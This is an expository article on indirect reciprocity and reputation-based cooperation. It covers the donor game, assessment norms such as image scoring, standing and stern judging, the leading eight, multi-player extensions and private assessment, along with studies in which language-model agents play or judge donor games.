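# Indirect reciprocity and reputation-based cooperation among AI agents

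## Helping strangers and the donor game

In indirect reciprocity, people help a stranger because of how that stranger has treated others. Those who help gain a good reputation, which later brings them help from people they have never met. Biologists use the idea to explain why humans cooperate so widely with non-relatives, and economists use it to explain how trade between strangers can work. Computer scientists have taken it up more recently because large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) have begun to act on people's behalf and will often deal with one another as strangers.

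The auction site eBay is an everyday example of cooperation based on reputation. A buyer pays a seller whom they will probably never deal with again, relying on what earlier buyers reported. In the system described in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 2005), each partner stated after a sale whether they were satisfied, which raised or lowered the other's public score by a point. Nowak and Sigmund considered this method very crude, but it seemed to them enough to build a reputation on.

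### Direct, downstream and upstream reciprocity

In direct reciprocity, I help you because you helped me. It works between two people who meet repeatedly and remember what the other did, and nobody else needs to know about it. In indirect reciprocity, someone other than the person I helped returns the help. Sigmund (2015) recounts in *The basis of morality* that the evolutionary biologist Richard Alexander defined the concept in 1979 and made it central to *The Biology of Moral Systems* (1987), where he even wrote that "moral systems are systems of indirect reciprocity".

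The return can travel by two routes. On the downstream route, Ann helps Ben, and Cara, who saw it or heard of it, later helps Ann. Cara is rewarding Ann's record. On the upstream route, Ann helps Ben, and Ben then helps Cara. Ben is passing on what he received, and he need know nothing about Cara at all. Sigmund's example is the person who holds a door open for the next comer after someone has held it for them. (Usage varies: Sigmund (2015), in *Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity*, attaches the two labels the other way round.)

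Upstream helping certainly happens, but it is hard to explain how it benefits the helper. *Clustering in Large Networks Does Not Promote Upstream Reciprocity* describes a model that Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson used in 1989 to try to explain it. Players stand in a ring, and each can give only to the next player. A player who receives something gives in the next step, so a gift travels round the ring and eventually returns to the person who started it. A single player who keeps the gift ends every chain that reaches them. Boyd and Richerson found that cooperation is unlikely unless the ring is small. Nowak and Sigmund attribute the weakness to the direction of the help, which goes to the next person whether or not that person has ever given anything.

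Downstream helping is directed at people who have helped others. Van Apeldoorn and Schram (2016), in *Indirect Reciprocity; A Field Experiment*, observed this on a website whose members ask for and offer services free of charge. They created member profiles that differed only in their history of serving others, sent a large number of requests from them, and found that members were more likely to grant requests from profiles with a record of service. Most authors who write "indirect reciprocity" without a qualifier mean this downstream form.

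### The donor game in numbers

Theorists isolate the mechanism by reducing it to a single decision in the donor game, which many papers call the donation game. Two players are paired at random and randomly assigned the roles of donor and recipient. Only the donor chooses, and can either help, which costs the donor c and gives the recipient a larger benefit b, or refuse, which leaves both where they were. Most papers call these choices "cooperate" and "defect".

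For example, Ann is the donor and Ben is the recipient, with c = 1 and b = 3. If Ann helps, she loses 1 point and Ben gains 3, for a combined gain of 2. If she refuses, neither score changes. In a single encounter, Ann does better by refusing, whoever Ben is and whatever he has done, because she would lose a point by helping and get nothing in return.

Now let the game go on, with the roles falling to everyone about equally often. A player's result over one turn as donor and one turn as recipient depends on what that player does and on what the rest do:

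| | The others help | The others refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **You help** | 3 − 1 = 2 | −1 |
| **You refuse** | 3 | 0 |

Refusing earns one point more than helping in either column. Yet each player earns 2 points if everyone helps and nothing if everyone refuses. These are the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of a conflict between private and common interest.

Direct reciprocity can give Ann a reason to help Ben if they are likely to meet again. Suppose Ben will return her help at their next meeting, which takes place with probability w. Ann loses 1 point by helping now and gains 3 points with probability w, so on average she gains more than she loses when 3w is greater than 1, that is, when w exceeds c/b, here one third. If the same two players never meet twice, w is zero. Ben can then neither return Ann's help nor retaliate if she refuses it, so any return she receives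 has to come from a third party who knows what she did.

In the standard design, therefore, players have many encounters but always with new partners. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, approximated this in a simulated population of 100 players, who can form 4,950 different pairs. They drew only 125 pairs at random in each generation, so repeat encounters were possible but too rare to matter.

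In small populations, it is hard to keep agents from meeting the same partner twice. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had 12 language-model agents play for 12 rounds, and they write that no agent meets an earlier partner again. This cannot be literally true. The agents swap roles every round, so the six who begin as donors only meet the six who begin as recipients, and in 12 rounds each agent must meet some of its six possible partners more than once. These repeat meetings probably have little effect, because the text given to a donor shows the recipient's latest donation but not a record of what the recipient gave that donor earlier in the game.

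Even a perfect design rules out only one explanation for helping. A donor who helps everybody, regardless of their record, is generous but is not practising downstream reciprocity. Evidence of downstream reciprocity would be help that varies with how the recipient treated others.

It also matters whether the players know when the game will end. If everyone knows that round 12 is the last, a good reputation has no value afterward, so a self-interested donor refuses to give in round 12. Nothing done in round 11 can then affect what happens in round 12, so the donor refuses in round 11 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove that refusing throughout is the only stable outcome for self-interested players of such a game, even if everybody sees every act. They use this result to criticize Vallinder and Hughes,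 whose game was finite. This criticism seems to me to read too much into the proof, which assumes that the players know the number of rounds, because Vallinder and Hughes did not tell their agents how many there would be.

### Assessment norms and action rules

If Cara is to reward Ann for helping Ben, she needs a way of judging what Ann did and a way of acting on the judgment. Every model of reputation has these two parts. The assessment norm says which reputation a donor earns by helping or refusing a given recipient. The action rule says whom a donor helps, given the reputations involved. (Many theorists write "assessment rule" for the first and keep "social norm" for the two together.)

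In one round, Ann is the donor and Ben is the recipient. Ann looks up Ben's reputation, and her action rule determines whether she helps him. Observers then apply their assessment norm to what she did and give her a new reputation, while Ben's stays the same. When Ann is next a recipient, her donor looks up her new reputation. In *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025) write the action rule as a function S(X, Y) and the assessment norm as a function R(X, Y, A), where X is the donor's reputation, Y is the recipient's and A is the act.

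Norms differ in how many of those three inputs they use, which theorists call the norm's order. Suppose Ann refuses to help Ben.

- A first-order norm looks only at the act. Ann refused, and that settles her reputation. Image scoring, under which helping is always good and refusing always bad, is of this order.
- A second-order norm looks at the recipient's reputation too. If Ben is known for refusing others, the norm can count Ann's act as a justified refusal and leave her good name alone, as simple standing does.
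- A third-order norm adds the donor's own reputation. It might excuse Ann for refusing a bad recipient if she was good beforehand, and hold the same refusal against her if she was already bad.

With only two labels, good and bad, every possible strategy can be counted. A first-order norm assigns a label to each of two acts, so there are 2² = 4 such norms, three of which are useless (under one of them, for instance, everybody is good). A second-order norm covers two acts towards two kinds of recipient, which makes four cases and 2⁴ = 16 norms. A third-order norm covers eight cases, so there are 2⁸ = 256, including the simpler norms as special cases. An action rule covers four cases, one for each combination of the donor's and the recipient's reputation, so there are 16 rules. An example is "help if the recipient is good, or if my own reputation is bad and needs repair". Pairing every norm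 with every action rule gives 256 × 16 = 4,096 strategies, few enough for theorists to check them all.

Limiting reputation to two labels is convenient but not necessary. In Nowak and Sigmund's 1998 model, a player's score rose by one each time the player helped and fell by one each time the player refused. A donor helped anyone whose score reached the donor's own threshold.

Higher-order norms need more information. To decide whether Ann's refusal was justified, Cara must know Ben's reputation. If Ben earned that reputation by refusing Dan, she must also know Dan's reputation, and so on. Experimenters often choose whether to supply this second-order information.

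Models differ in whose opinion counts as a player's reputation. Under public assessment, everyone holds the same opinion of a given player, even if they don't all see every act. The theorists Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa assumed that one observer sees each act and everyone else adopts that observer's verdict. Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023) point out in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* that a central authority that does all the rating would have the same effect. Under private assessment, each observer keeps their own list of opinions, so a population of 12 has up to 144 opinions, including each player's opinion of itself, instead of 12 shared labels.

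Private opinions can diverge even when everyone follows the same norm and sees the same act. Suppose Cara thinks Ben is bad and Dan thinks he is good, perhaps because Dan missed something Ben did. If Ann then refuses to help Ben, under simple standing Cara must still think Ann is good, while Dan must now think she is bad. How far such disagreements spread and how they affect cooperation depend heavily on the norm.

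### How a language model becomes a player

A language model continues the text it is given, called the prompt. Researchers make the model a donor by describing the game in the prompt and reading the continuation as its move.

Vallinder and Hughes print their prompts. The first explains that each player starts with 10 units, the donor gives up some amount, and the recipient gets double that amount. It also gives the agent the goal of holding as many units as possible after the final round, and states that the best-performing half will survive into the next generation. Before play begins, the agent writes a one-sentence strategy. Each time it is the donor, it receives a prompt containing that strategy, both players' holdings and the reputation information. In one example, the recipient had given away 60% of its resources in round 3. Its partner in that round had given away 50% in round 2, to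 an agent that had given away 50% in round 1. The prompt ends with a request for brief reasoning and then the number of units the agent gives up, which becomes its donation.

This set-up differs from the textbook game in two ways. Help comes in degrees, so someone has to decide whether a gift of 10% is a small kindness or a refusal. The prompt also gives the agent a raw record without labels, which the agent has to interpret itself. Its assessment norm, if it has one, is therefore somewhere in its reasoning, and the experimenter sees only the donation. Zhu and colleagues keep the choice binary, and they also give each agent a memory of its own experience and a public log of gossip.

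Other researchers ask models to judge donors directly. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, described to each model a donor who helped or refused someone, included the model's own prior opinion of the recipient, and asked whether the donor was good or bad. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) reports a similar test for three-player games, in which GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had to return a 1 for approval or a 0 for disapproval, with a reason of at most 15 words. The models have no stake in the outcome of these tests. Their answers are evidence about their assessment norms but don't establish whom they would help as donors.

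A model can give different replies to the same prompt. It assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and a setting called temperature controls how the program picks among them. At temperature 0 the program always picks the most likely token, and at higher temperatures it picks less likely tokens more often. Vallinder and Hughes used 0.8 because they wanted agents built on the same model to come up with different strategies. The three-player study used a temperature of 0, presented each case to the models 50 times and recorded the fraction of approvals.

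Results also vary with the wording of the prompt, and temperature does not control this variation. Pires and colleagues wrote 43,200 prompts that varied the names, the characters' gender and cultural background, and the kind of help at stake. Nearly all of the 21 models they tested changed their verdicts with these details, most of all with the setting of the story.

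## Theory: which reputation rules keep helping stable

To test a reputation rule, theorists imagine a population in which everybody follows it, then add a few players who behave differently. If the newcomers always earn less than the residents, they die out, and the rule is an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS). Refusers, who never help anybody, are the obvious threat to a population of helpers. But unconditional helpers, who help everybody, are the ones who undermine image scoring, the best-known early rule.

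### Image scoring and the condition qb > c

Alongside their 1998 simulations, Nowak and Sigmund built a simpler model they could solve on paper. A player's score is good if the player helped on their last turn as donor, and bad if they refused. A discriminator helps recipients with a good score and refuses those with a bad one. Donors know a recipient's score with probability q, and discriminators assume an unknown score is good.

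Take a population of discriminators who all have good scores, and count one turn as donor and one as recipient. A discriminator pays c and receives b, which leaves b − c. A lone refuser pays nothing. A fraction q of donors know the refuser's record and refuse in turn, while the rest help, so the refuser receives (1 − q)b on average. Helping therefore earns more when

b − c > (1 − q)b, which simplifies to qb > c.

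With b = 3 and c = 1, helping is stable only if donors know the recipient's record more than a third of the time. If they know it half the time, a discriminator earns 2 and a refuser 1.5. If they know it only a quarter of the time, the refuser earns 2.25 and refusing spreads. In general, the probability q that a donor knows the recipient's record must exceed c/b. Nowak and Sigmund noted that this condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule in biology, under which helping a relative can evolve if the degree of relatedness exceeds c/b.

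This short calculation leaves out the start of the game, when a refuser has not yet refused anyone and still looks good. In the full version, the average number of rounds must also exceed (qb + c)/(qb − c). With the same costs and benefits, that means more than two rounds if donors know every record and more than five if they know half.

Discriminators also have to be fairly common at the start. Glynatsi and colleagues show that refusing everybody is stable under every assessment norm, because a good reputation brings no benefit among people who never help. In a game that lasts ten rounds on average, with b = 3, c = 1 and every score known, Nowak and Sigmund's formula implies that refusers outcompete discriminators if discriminators make up less than about 41% of the population.

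People's records are harder to know in larger groups. In one set of simulations, about ten randomly chosen players saw each act. Over the long run, strategies that help players with a clean record made up 90% of the population in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100.

### Why refusing a bad recipient does not pay

When Nowak and Sigmund let strategies mutate, their populations usually cycled. Discriminators displaced refusers, unconditional helpers gradually replaced discriminators, and refusers then returned to exploit the unconditional helpers. Without refusers, nobody has a bad score, so discriminators and unconditional helpers behave identically and earn the same. Their shares therefore drift at random, and once there are too few discriminators, refusers can invade. Cooperation lasted much longer in simulations without unconditional helpers. It was also more robust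 when refusers tried to invade more often, because there was less time between attempts for discriminators to drift to low numbers.

Mistakes turn this drift into steady selection for unconditional helpers. Suppose Ann meant to help Ben but failed, and now has a bad score. Cara is the next donor to meet her. By refusing to help, Cara saves c = 1, but image scoring gives her a bad score. She can regain a good score the next time she is a donor. On average she will be a recipient once before then, so she loses one benefit, b = 3. She does better by helping Ann, and so would anyone else in her position. As long as mistakes keep giving people bad scores, unconditional helpers earn more than discriminators.

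Glynatsi and colleagues derive an exact condition that makes the difficulty plain. Let R be the probability that a donor comes out of an encounter with a good reputation, and let Δv be how much more a good player earns in the long run than a bad one. A donor with reputation X who meets a recipient with reputation Y should help if

[R(X, Y, help) − R(X, Y, refuse)] × Δv > c

and should refuse if the left side is smaller than c. For discriminators to be stable, the left side has to exceed c when the recipient is good and fall short of it when the recipient is bad. Image scoring ignores the recipient, so the left side is the same number in both cases. If a good name is valuable enough to make people help the good, it is also valuable enough to make them help the bad.

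This is a second-order free-rider problem. Refusers are ordinary free riders, who take help without giving any. Unconditional helpers do give help, but they benefit when others punish refusers, without lowering their own scores by doing so themselves. Nowak and Sigmund had noted that a discriminator who refuses low scorers "pays for this by having his own score reduced", but the consequences became clear only later. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* credits Leimar and Hammerstein (2001), and Panchanathan and Boyd (2003) in *A tale of two defectors*, with showing that image scoring cannot keep cooperation stable once donors who intend to help sometimes fail.

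Nowak and Sigmund also tried keeping image scoring but changing the action rule, so that a donor helps if the recipient's score is high enough or if the donor's own score is low and needs raising. With full information, 70% of encounters ended in help. But players with low scores helped indiscriminately, which benefited unconditional refusers so much that unconditional refusal became the most common single strategy.

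Roberts (2015), in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, replaced random pairing with a model in which players could give to anyone in their group or to nobody. Cooperation was then almost complete, whereas random pairing had produced cycles. A donor who has a choice can avoid one player by helping another, and so loses no score. This only works where donors can choose whom to help, which the standard donor game doesn't allow.

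Another approach is to excuse some refusals at random. Murase and Hilbe (2023), in *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic rules*, mention a norm of this kind called generous scoring, which Laura Schmid and colleagues had proposed. In the inequality above, if b = 3, c = 1, and a refuser keeps a good name two times in three, the left side equals c exactly. Donors then earn the same whether they help or refuse. Discriminators therefore lose nothing by refusing to help those with a bad name, but selection does not protect discriminators against drift.

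### Standing and justified refusal

The economist Robert Sugden had described a different way of judging donors in 1986, twelve years before image scoring. Everybody begins in good standing, and a donor loses it only by refusing to help someone in good standing. Cara can then refuse Ann and keep her good standing, because her refusal is justified. Panchanathan and Boyd found that a strategy based on standing is evolutionarily stable even with errors. The two defectors of their title are the donor who refuses out of selfishness and the donor who refuses in order to punish. Image scoring treats them alike because it doesn't use the second-order information needed to tell them apart.

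The four most discussed norms all approve of helping a good recipient and condemn refusing one. They differ in what they make of a donor who meets a bad recipient:

| Norm | Helps good | Refuses good | Helps bad | Refuses bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Image scoring** | good | bad | good | bad |
| **Simple standing** | good | bad | good | good |
| **Stern judging** | good | bad | bad | good |
| **Shunning** | good | bad | bad | bad |

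A single mistake shows how much the last two columns matter. Suppose everyone starts with a good reputation and holds the same opinions of others, and all donors intend to help those with good reputations and refuse those with bad ones. Ann then accidentally fails to help Ben.

| Encounter | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Ann fails to help Ben** | Ann becomes bad | Ann becomes bad | Ann becomes bad | Ann becomes bad |
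| **2. Cara meets Ann and refuses** | Cara becomes bad | Cara stays good | Cara stays good | Cara becomes bad |
| **3. Dan meets Cara** | Dan refuses and becomes bad | Dan helps and stays good | Dan helps and stays good | Dan refuses and becomes bad |
| **4. Ann meets Ben again and helps** | Ann is good; Cara and Dan are bad | All are good | All are good | Ann is good; Cara and Dan are bad |

Under simple standing and stern judging, Ann is refused help once because of her mistake and regains her good name as soon as she helps somebody. Under image scoring and shunning, her mistake has also given bad names to two people who only followed the rules. A bad player is a recipient about as often as a donor, so on average each one gives another player a bad name before clearing their own. The bad names therefore persist, and new mistakes add to them.

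Let h be the long-run share of players with a good reputation, and suppose observers assign the wrong reputation with a small probability μ. Under simple standing and stern judging, a donor who follows the rules deserves a good reputation whoever the recipient is, so h = 1 − μ. Under image scoring and shunning, such a donor deserves one only after meeting a recipient with a good reputation, so h = h(1 − μ) + (1 − h)μ, whose only solution is h = 1/2. With a 2% error rate, 98% of players have a good reputation under the first two norms and 50% under the other two, and donors refuse to help the rest.

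The Shunning norm is nonetheless stable. A donor who meets a bad recipient gets a bad reputation whether or not it helps, so it has no reason to help. Stability therefore cannot be the only requirement, because a stable norm can produce little help.

Simple standing and stern judging differ in how they treat someone who helps a bad player. If Dan had helped Ann while she was bad, he would have needlessly lost 1 from his payoff under either norm. Simple standing would have left him with a good name, but stern judging would have made him bad, so the next donor would have refused to help him. Both norms make unconditional helping unprofitable, but stern judging penalizes it more heavily.

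Murase and Hilbe found, unexpectedly, that shunning can work if norms change the recipient's reputation as well as the donor's. Suppose that when Cara refuses Ann, Cara becomes bad but Ann becomes good again. The bad reputation then passes from one person to the next without multiplying, and it disappears once its holder gets a turn as donor and helps someone good. This version is stable and highly cooperative, although it never treats a refusal as justified. It requires b to exceed 2c because a player with a bad reputation loses it at the next encounter in either role, and a donor refuses them in that encounter only half the time, so the expected penalty is b/2 instead of b.

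### The leading eight

Earlier work had tested individual proposals, such as image scoring and standing. In *How should we define goodness?* (2004), Ohtsuki and Iwasa checked all 4,096 pairings of a third-order norm with an action rule. Their model assumes a very large population, public assessment, and occasional mistakes by both donors and observers. For each pairing, they calculated how many players would have a good reputation in the long run and what the residents would earn, then compared those earnings with those of rare players who used a different action rule. The rare players could not introduce a norm of their own, because a few dissenters do not change public opinion.

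Only eight combinations were stable and also kept cooperation high. Ohtsuki and Iwasa named them the leading eight, and two years later described all eight as nice, retaliatory, apologetic and forgiving. Under all eight, good players help each other and stay good. A donor who refuses to help a good recipient becomes bad, but a good donor refuses to help a bad recipient and stays good. A bad donor helps a good recipient and becomes good again.

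Murase and Hilbe later proved that these requirements follow from stability and full cooperation together, at least for norms of this type whose bad players are supposed to help the good. They first show that nearly everybody must have a good name. If both reputations were common, nearly universal help would mean helping people regardless of reputation, and refusers would take over. Good donors must then refuse bad recipients, because almost every donor is good and a bad name would otherwise do its holder no harm. These refusals must leave the donor's own name intact, or bad marks would spread as they do under image scoring. Finally, donors must get a good name for helping a good recipient and a bad name for refusing one, or they would have no reason to help.

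This argument fixes five of the eight cases that a norm has to cover. The remaining three can go either way, and 2³ = 8:

| Norm | Good donor helps bad | Bad donor helps bad | Bad donor refuses bad | What a bad donor does when meeting a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **L1 (standing)** | good | good | bad | helps |
| **L2 (consistent standing)** | bad | good | bad | helps |
| **L3 (simple standing)** | good | good | good | refuses |
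| **L4** | good | bad | good | refuses |
| **L5** | bad | good | good | refuses |
| **L6 (stern judging)** | bad | bad | good | refuses |
| **L7 (staying)** | good | bad | bad | refuses |
| **L8 (judging)** | bad | bad | bad | refuses |

Of the "leading eight" rules, only simple standing and stern judging assign reputations without using the donor's earlier reputation. Image scoring and shunning are not among the eight because, under both, a good donor who refuses to help a bad recipient gets a bad reputation.

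When mistakes are very rare, all eight are stable whenever b exceeds c, the weakest possible condition. A player who wrongly refuses to help saves c but loses one benefit b before they can repair their reputation. The proof also identified sixteen further norms, the "secondary sixteen", which are stable only if b exceeds 2c. Under these norms, a bad player refuses to help a good recipient and regains a good reputation by doing so. Someone who wrongly refuses to help therefore still loses b but saves c twice, once on the original refusal and once on the refusal that restores their reputation. Murase and Hilbe checked by computer that no other norm of this type qualifies, even at higher benefits.

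More frequent mistakes raise the bar. For stern judging, Glynatsi and colleagues give the exact requirement:

b/c > 1 / [(1 − ε)(1 − μₑ)(1 − 2μ)]

Here ε is the chance that observers mistake a refusal for help, μₑ the chance that a donor who means to help fails to, and μ the chance that the donor is assigned the wrong reputation. If all three are 5%, b must exceed about 1.23 times c. The threshold rises to 1.54 times c at 10% each and about 2.6 times c at 20%. With b = 3 and c = 1, stern judging remains stable even at 20%, although many players would have undeserved bad reputations.

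For helping to remain stable, agents must also be patient enough, because the reward for helping comes later. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) considers agents that value a payoff one step ahead at a fraction γ of an immediate one. It shows that, when errors are vanishingly rare, the leading eight are stable for such agents if and only if γ exceeds c/b. For b = 3 and c = 1, this threshold is again one third.

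None of these results explains why a population would come to adopt one of the eight. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, addressed this with a model of multilevel selection, in which individuals compete within groups and groups compete with one another. In the model, mutation and selection led to stern judging. They attribute its success to its simplicity, since it gives an unambiguous verdict in every case and combines harsh punishment with prompt forgiveness. The result depends on groups competing in the way the model assumes. The case for stern judging also weakens when observers form separate and sometimes mistaken opinions. The leading eight then fall into three types that sustain different degrees of cooperation, according to *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* (2023).

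### Groups of three or more

The donor game has one recipient, who is either good or bad, but people who share a cost in a group may face good and bad partners at once. In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Ming Wei and colleagues extend the search for stable norms to such groups. Their players meet in groups of three, and each decides whether to put one unit into a common pot. The game multiplies the pot by a factor R and divides it equally among all three, whether or not they contributed.

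Suppose R = 2. If all three contribute, each gets back 2 units and is 1 unit better off. If one holds back, the pot is worth 4, so the free rider gains 1.33 and each contributor gains only 0.33. A player therefore gains more by holding back, just as a player in the donor game gains more by refusing to help.

A norm now has to cover twelve cases, depending on whether the player is good or bad, whether the other two are both good, mixed or both bad, and whether the player contributes. An action rule has to cover six. Together they allow 2¹⁸ = 262,144 combinations, and Wei and colleagues tested all of them. With R = 2 and a 2% rate for each type of error, they found 656 stable combinations that involve some cooperation. As R falls and contributing becomes less worthwhile, the number drops to 250 at R = 1.5 and 128 at R = 1.1. The same 128 also achieve the highest cooperation when R = 2, with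 players earning more than 91% of what they would earn if everyone always contributed.

These 128 share a principle the paper calls "all good, help; one bad, halt". Everyone should contribute when both partners are good. A good player with exactly one bad partner should hold back, and keeps a good reputation for doing so. This fixes five of the twelve cases and leaves seven open, which gives 2⁷ = 128 combinations. In groups of four, the same principle leaves eleven cases open and gives 2,048 combinations. With a single partner, it reduces to the leading eight. Wei and colleagues also compared the principle with the judgments of two language models, which rarely rated holding back over one bad partner as good.

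Withholding contributions because of one bad partner also penalizes the good partner, but a more lenient rule, under which players hold back only when both partners are bad, would let rare free riders keep collecting from the pot. When free riders are rare, each one is usually the only bad player in its group. It hardly matters how the norm treats groups with two bad partners, because they are so rare that selection has little effect there.

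The harshness reduces contributions when someone gets a bad name by mistake. If a player accidentally fails to contribute, both partners in that player's next group withhold their contributions, so three contributions are missing in total. If the player did contribute but observers wrongly assigned a bad name, only the partners' two contributions are missing. A 1% rate of accidental failures therefore lowers the group's earnings by roughly 3%, and a 1% rate of wrongly assigned bad names lowers them by roughly 2%.

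Cooperation can also collapse in groups in a way that it cannot in pairs. With pairs, the rate at which the share of good players changes is a quadratic function of that share. Errors make the rate positive when nobody is good and negative when everybody is, so it crosses zero only once in between, and the population reaches the same level from any starting point. With groups of three, the function is cubic and can cross zero three times, which creates a high stable level, a low stable level and a tipping point between them. A population that starts above the tipping point recovers its good reputations, while one that starts below it declines until almost everybody is bad and hardly anyone contributes.

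Wei and colleagues found this in only 12 of the 128 combinations, the ones that make it hard for a bad player to regain a good reputation. In the strictest of them, a bad player can do so only by contributing in a group where both partners are good. If 10% of the population is good, a bad player in the donor game meets a good recipient one time in ten, but in a group of three both partners are good only one time in a hundred. After a collapse, lowering the error rate to its earlier level may not restore cooperation.

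The collapse also requires observers to assign undeserved bad reputations far more often than undeserved good ones. In the paper's main example, observers wrongly assign a bad reputation 5% of the time and a good one 0.01% of the time, a ratio of 500 to 1. Wei and colleagues varied this ratio for only one group of norms, and there the low-cooperation state disappeared once false bad reputations were no more than about 20 times as common as false good ones. Undeserved good reputations make free riders harder to spot while cooperation is high, but after a collapse they supply the well-regarded partners that players with bad reputations need to recover.

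## Theory: disagreement, gossip and who can see

The proofs behind the leading eight norms assume public assessment, so everyone agrees on whether a refusal to help is justified. When people judge for themselves, some miss or misread an act that others see. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* points out that one resulting disagreement can lead to more.

### How opinions drift apart

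Suppose Cara and Dan watch every act in a population, and each independently reaches the wrong verdict with probability e. The chance that exactly one of them errs is

d = 2e(1 − e).

With e = 0.01, d is about 2%.

Under image scoring, an observer's verdict on a donor depends only on the donor's act. Two observers who see the same act agree unless exactly one of them errs, which happens with probability d, so they agree with probability 1 − d, or 98%. A disagreement about a player lasts only until that player is next a donor, when both observers judge the player afresh.

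Under stern judging the verdict also depends on what the observer thinks of the recipient. If Cara thinks Ben is good and Dan thinks he is bad, they reach opposite verdicts on Ann whatever she does to him. If she helps, Cara approves and Dan disapproves, and if she refuses, it is the other way round. They can agree about her only by accident, when exactly one of them errs. So if a is the probability that they agree about a random player, the next judgment changes it to

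a′ = a(1 − d) + (1 − a)d.

Setting a′ equal to a gives a = 1/2, however small the error rate, so agreement eventually falls to the level expected by chance. Fewer errors only slow the decline, because each judgment multiplies the distance from 1/2 by 1 − 2d. With e = 0.01, two observers who start with identical opinions agree about 75% of the time after judging each player 17 times and 57% after 50 times.

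Reputations then have nothing to do with conduct. Half the population thinks well of any given player, including one who always refuses to help. With b = 3 and c = 1, a refuser among stern judges receives 1.5 on average and gives up nothing. A discriminator also receives 1.5 but gives up 0.5 by helping half the time, which leaves 1.

The kind of mistake an observer makes can matter. *Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness* (2025) separates perception errors, where the observer mistakes the act, from assessment errors, where the observer attaches the wrong label. Under image scoring and stern judging, the two have the same effect because a different act always leads to a different label. Under simple standing, a donor who meets a bad recipient is labeled good whether or not they help, so misreading that act doesn't change the label.

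Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2023), in *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*, give equations that allow all four norms to be compared. In their model, each observer privately judges a donor by one randomly chosen encounter, so two observers may have seen different acts. The donor's opinion of the recipient determines the act, and the observer's opinion of the recipient determines how it looks. For a population of discriminators with 1% assessment errors and no slips by donors, the equations give these shares of people who think well of each kind of player:

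| Norm | A discriminator | A lone unconditional helper | A lone refuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Image scoring** | 50% | 99% | 1% |
| **Simple standing** | 91% | 99% | 10% |
| **Stern judging** | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| **Shunning** | 1% | 2% | 1% |

Simple standing is the most robust rule because helping always counts as good, so disagreements can spread only through refusals. But a discriminator sometimes refuses someone the observer considers good, which an unconditional helper never does. With b = 3 and c = 1, the unconditional helper earns 1.97 and the discriminator 1.82. Private opinions therefore bring back the problem that standing was meant to solve, in which unconditional helpers spread and refusers can then exploit them.

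### The leading eight with private opinions

In *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) simulated all eight norms with each player forming its own opinions of the others. In the main simulations, each bystander had a 90% chance of seeing an act, and anyone who learned of it misread it 5% of the time.

They first kept strategies fixed, in a population with equal numbers of unconditional helpers, refusers and followers of one norm. Under stern judging (L6), opinions became random, as the calculation above predicts. Under judging (L8), the norm's followers came to think everybody was bad. Under four norms, L3 to L6, refusers had a good reputation between 31% and 50% of the time. These are the norms under which a bad donor earns a good reputation by refusing a bad recipient, so refusers can become good by refusing one another.

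Hilbe and colleagues also analysed what happens after a single disagreement, when one player thinks badly of one other, all other opinions are good, and nobody makes any further mistakes. Under L1, L2, L3 and L5, the population always returns to full agreement, and under L4 and L7 it almost always does. Under stern judging and judging, a population of N players recovers with probability 1 − 1/N. Otherwise it splits permanently, with one player and the rest of the population each regarding the other as bad.

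For N = 50 that is a 98% chance of recovery, but recovery under these two norms takes 175 rounds on average, with one donor acting per round. At the error rates in the simulations, about 45 people learn of each act and about two of them misread it, so hundreds of new errors occur before the population could have recovered from the first.

Next they let players imitate those who earned more, with b = 5 and c = 1. Each norm competed with unconditional helping and unconditional refusal:

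| Norm | Share of the time players used it |
|---|---|
| **L1 (standing)** | 30% |
| **L2 (consistent standing)** | 89% |
| **L3, L4, L5, L6** | under 1% each |
| **L7 (staying)** | 24% |
| **L8 (judging)** | 50%, but with no helping |

Consistent standing did best, but cooperation under it rarely exceeded 65%. Like stern judging, it gives a donor only one way to earn a good reputation in each situation. The two norms differ when a bad donor meets a bad recipient: consistent standing requires the donor to help, while stern judging requires the donor to refuse. A larger benefit from being helped did not solve the problem, because unconditional helpers could then invade.

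Private opinions can thus reverse the ranking of norms. In Pires and colleagues' evolutionary model, with b again five times c, stern judging produced average cooperation of about 96% under public reputations, and image scoring 51%. Under private reputations, a norm close to stern judging produced almost no cooperation, while one close to image scoring still produced a moderate amount. Glynatsi and colleagues' exact stability conditions, under which stern judging tolerates error rates of 20%, apply only to public assessment.

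### Judging people on more than one act

In all these models, one observed act can change a player's label from good to bad. Schmid and colleagues replaced the two labels with a score that each observer keeps privately, for example from −5 to +5. An observer adds a point for an act the norm approves of, subtracts one for an act it condemns, and treats anyone at zero or above as good. If an observer misjudges a player with a score of +4, the score drops to +3 and the player still gets help.

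With 5% errors and the same costs and benefits as before, L1, L2 and L7 each made up more than 80% of the population over the long run, and cooperation under them approached 90%. Cooperation stayed above 80% when the error rate doubled. Judging, which had produced no cooperation with two labels, also sustained a good deal of it. L3 to L6 still failed, including simple standing and stern judging, the only two of the eight that ignore the donor's earlier reputation. Schmid and colleagues conclude that private assessment adds a requirement to those Ohtsuki and Iwasa found: a norm must never approve of a bad player for refusing another bad player.

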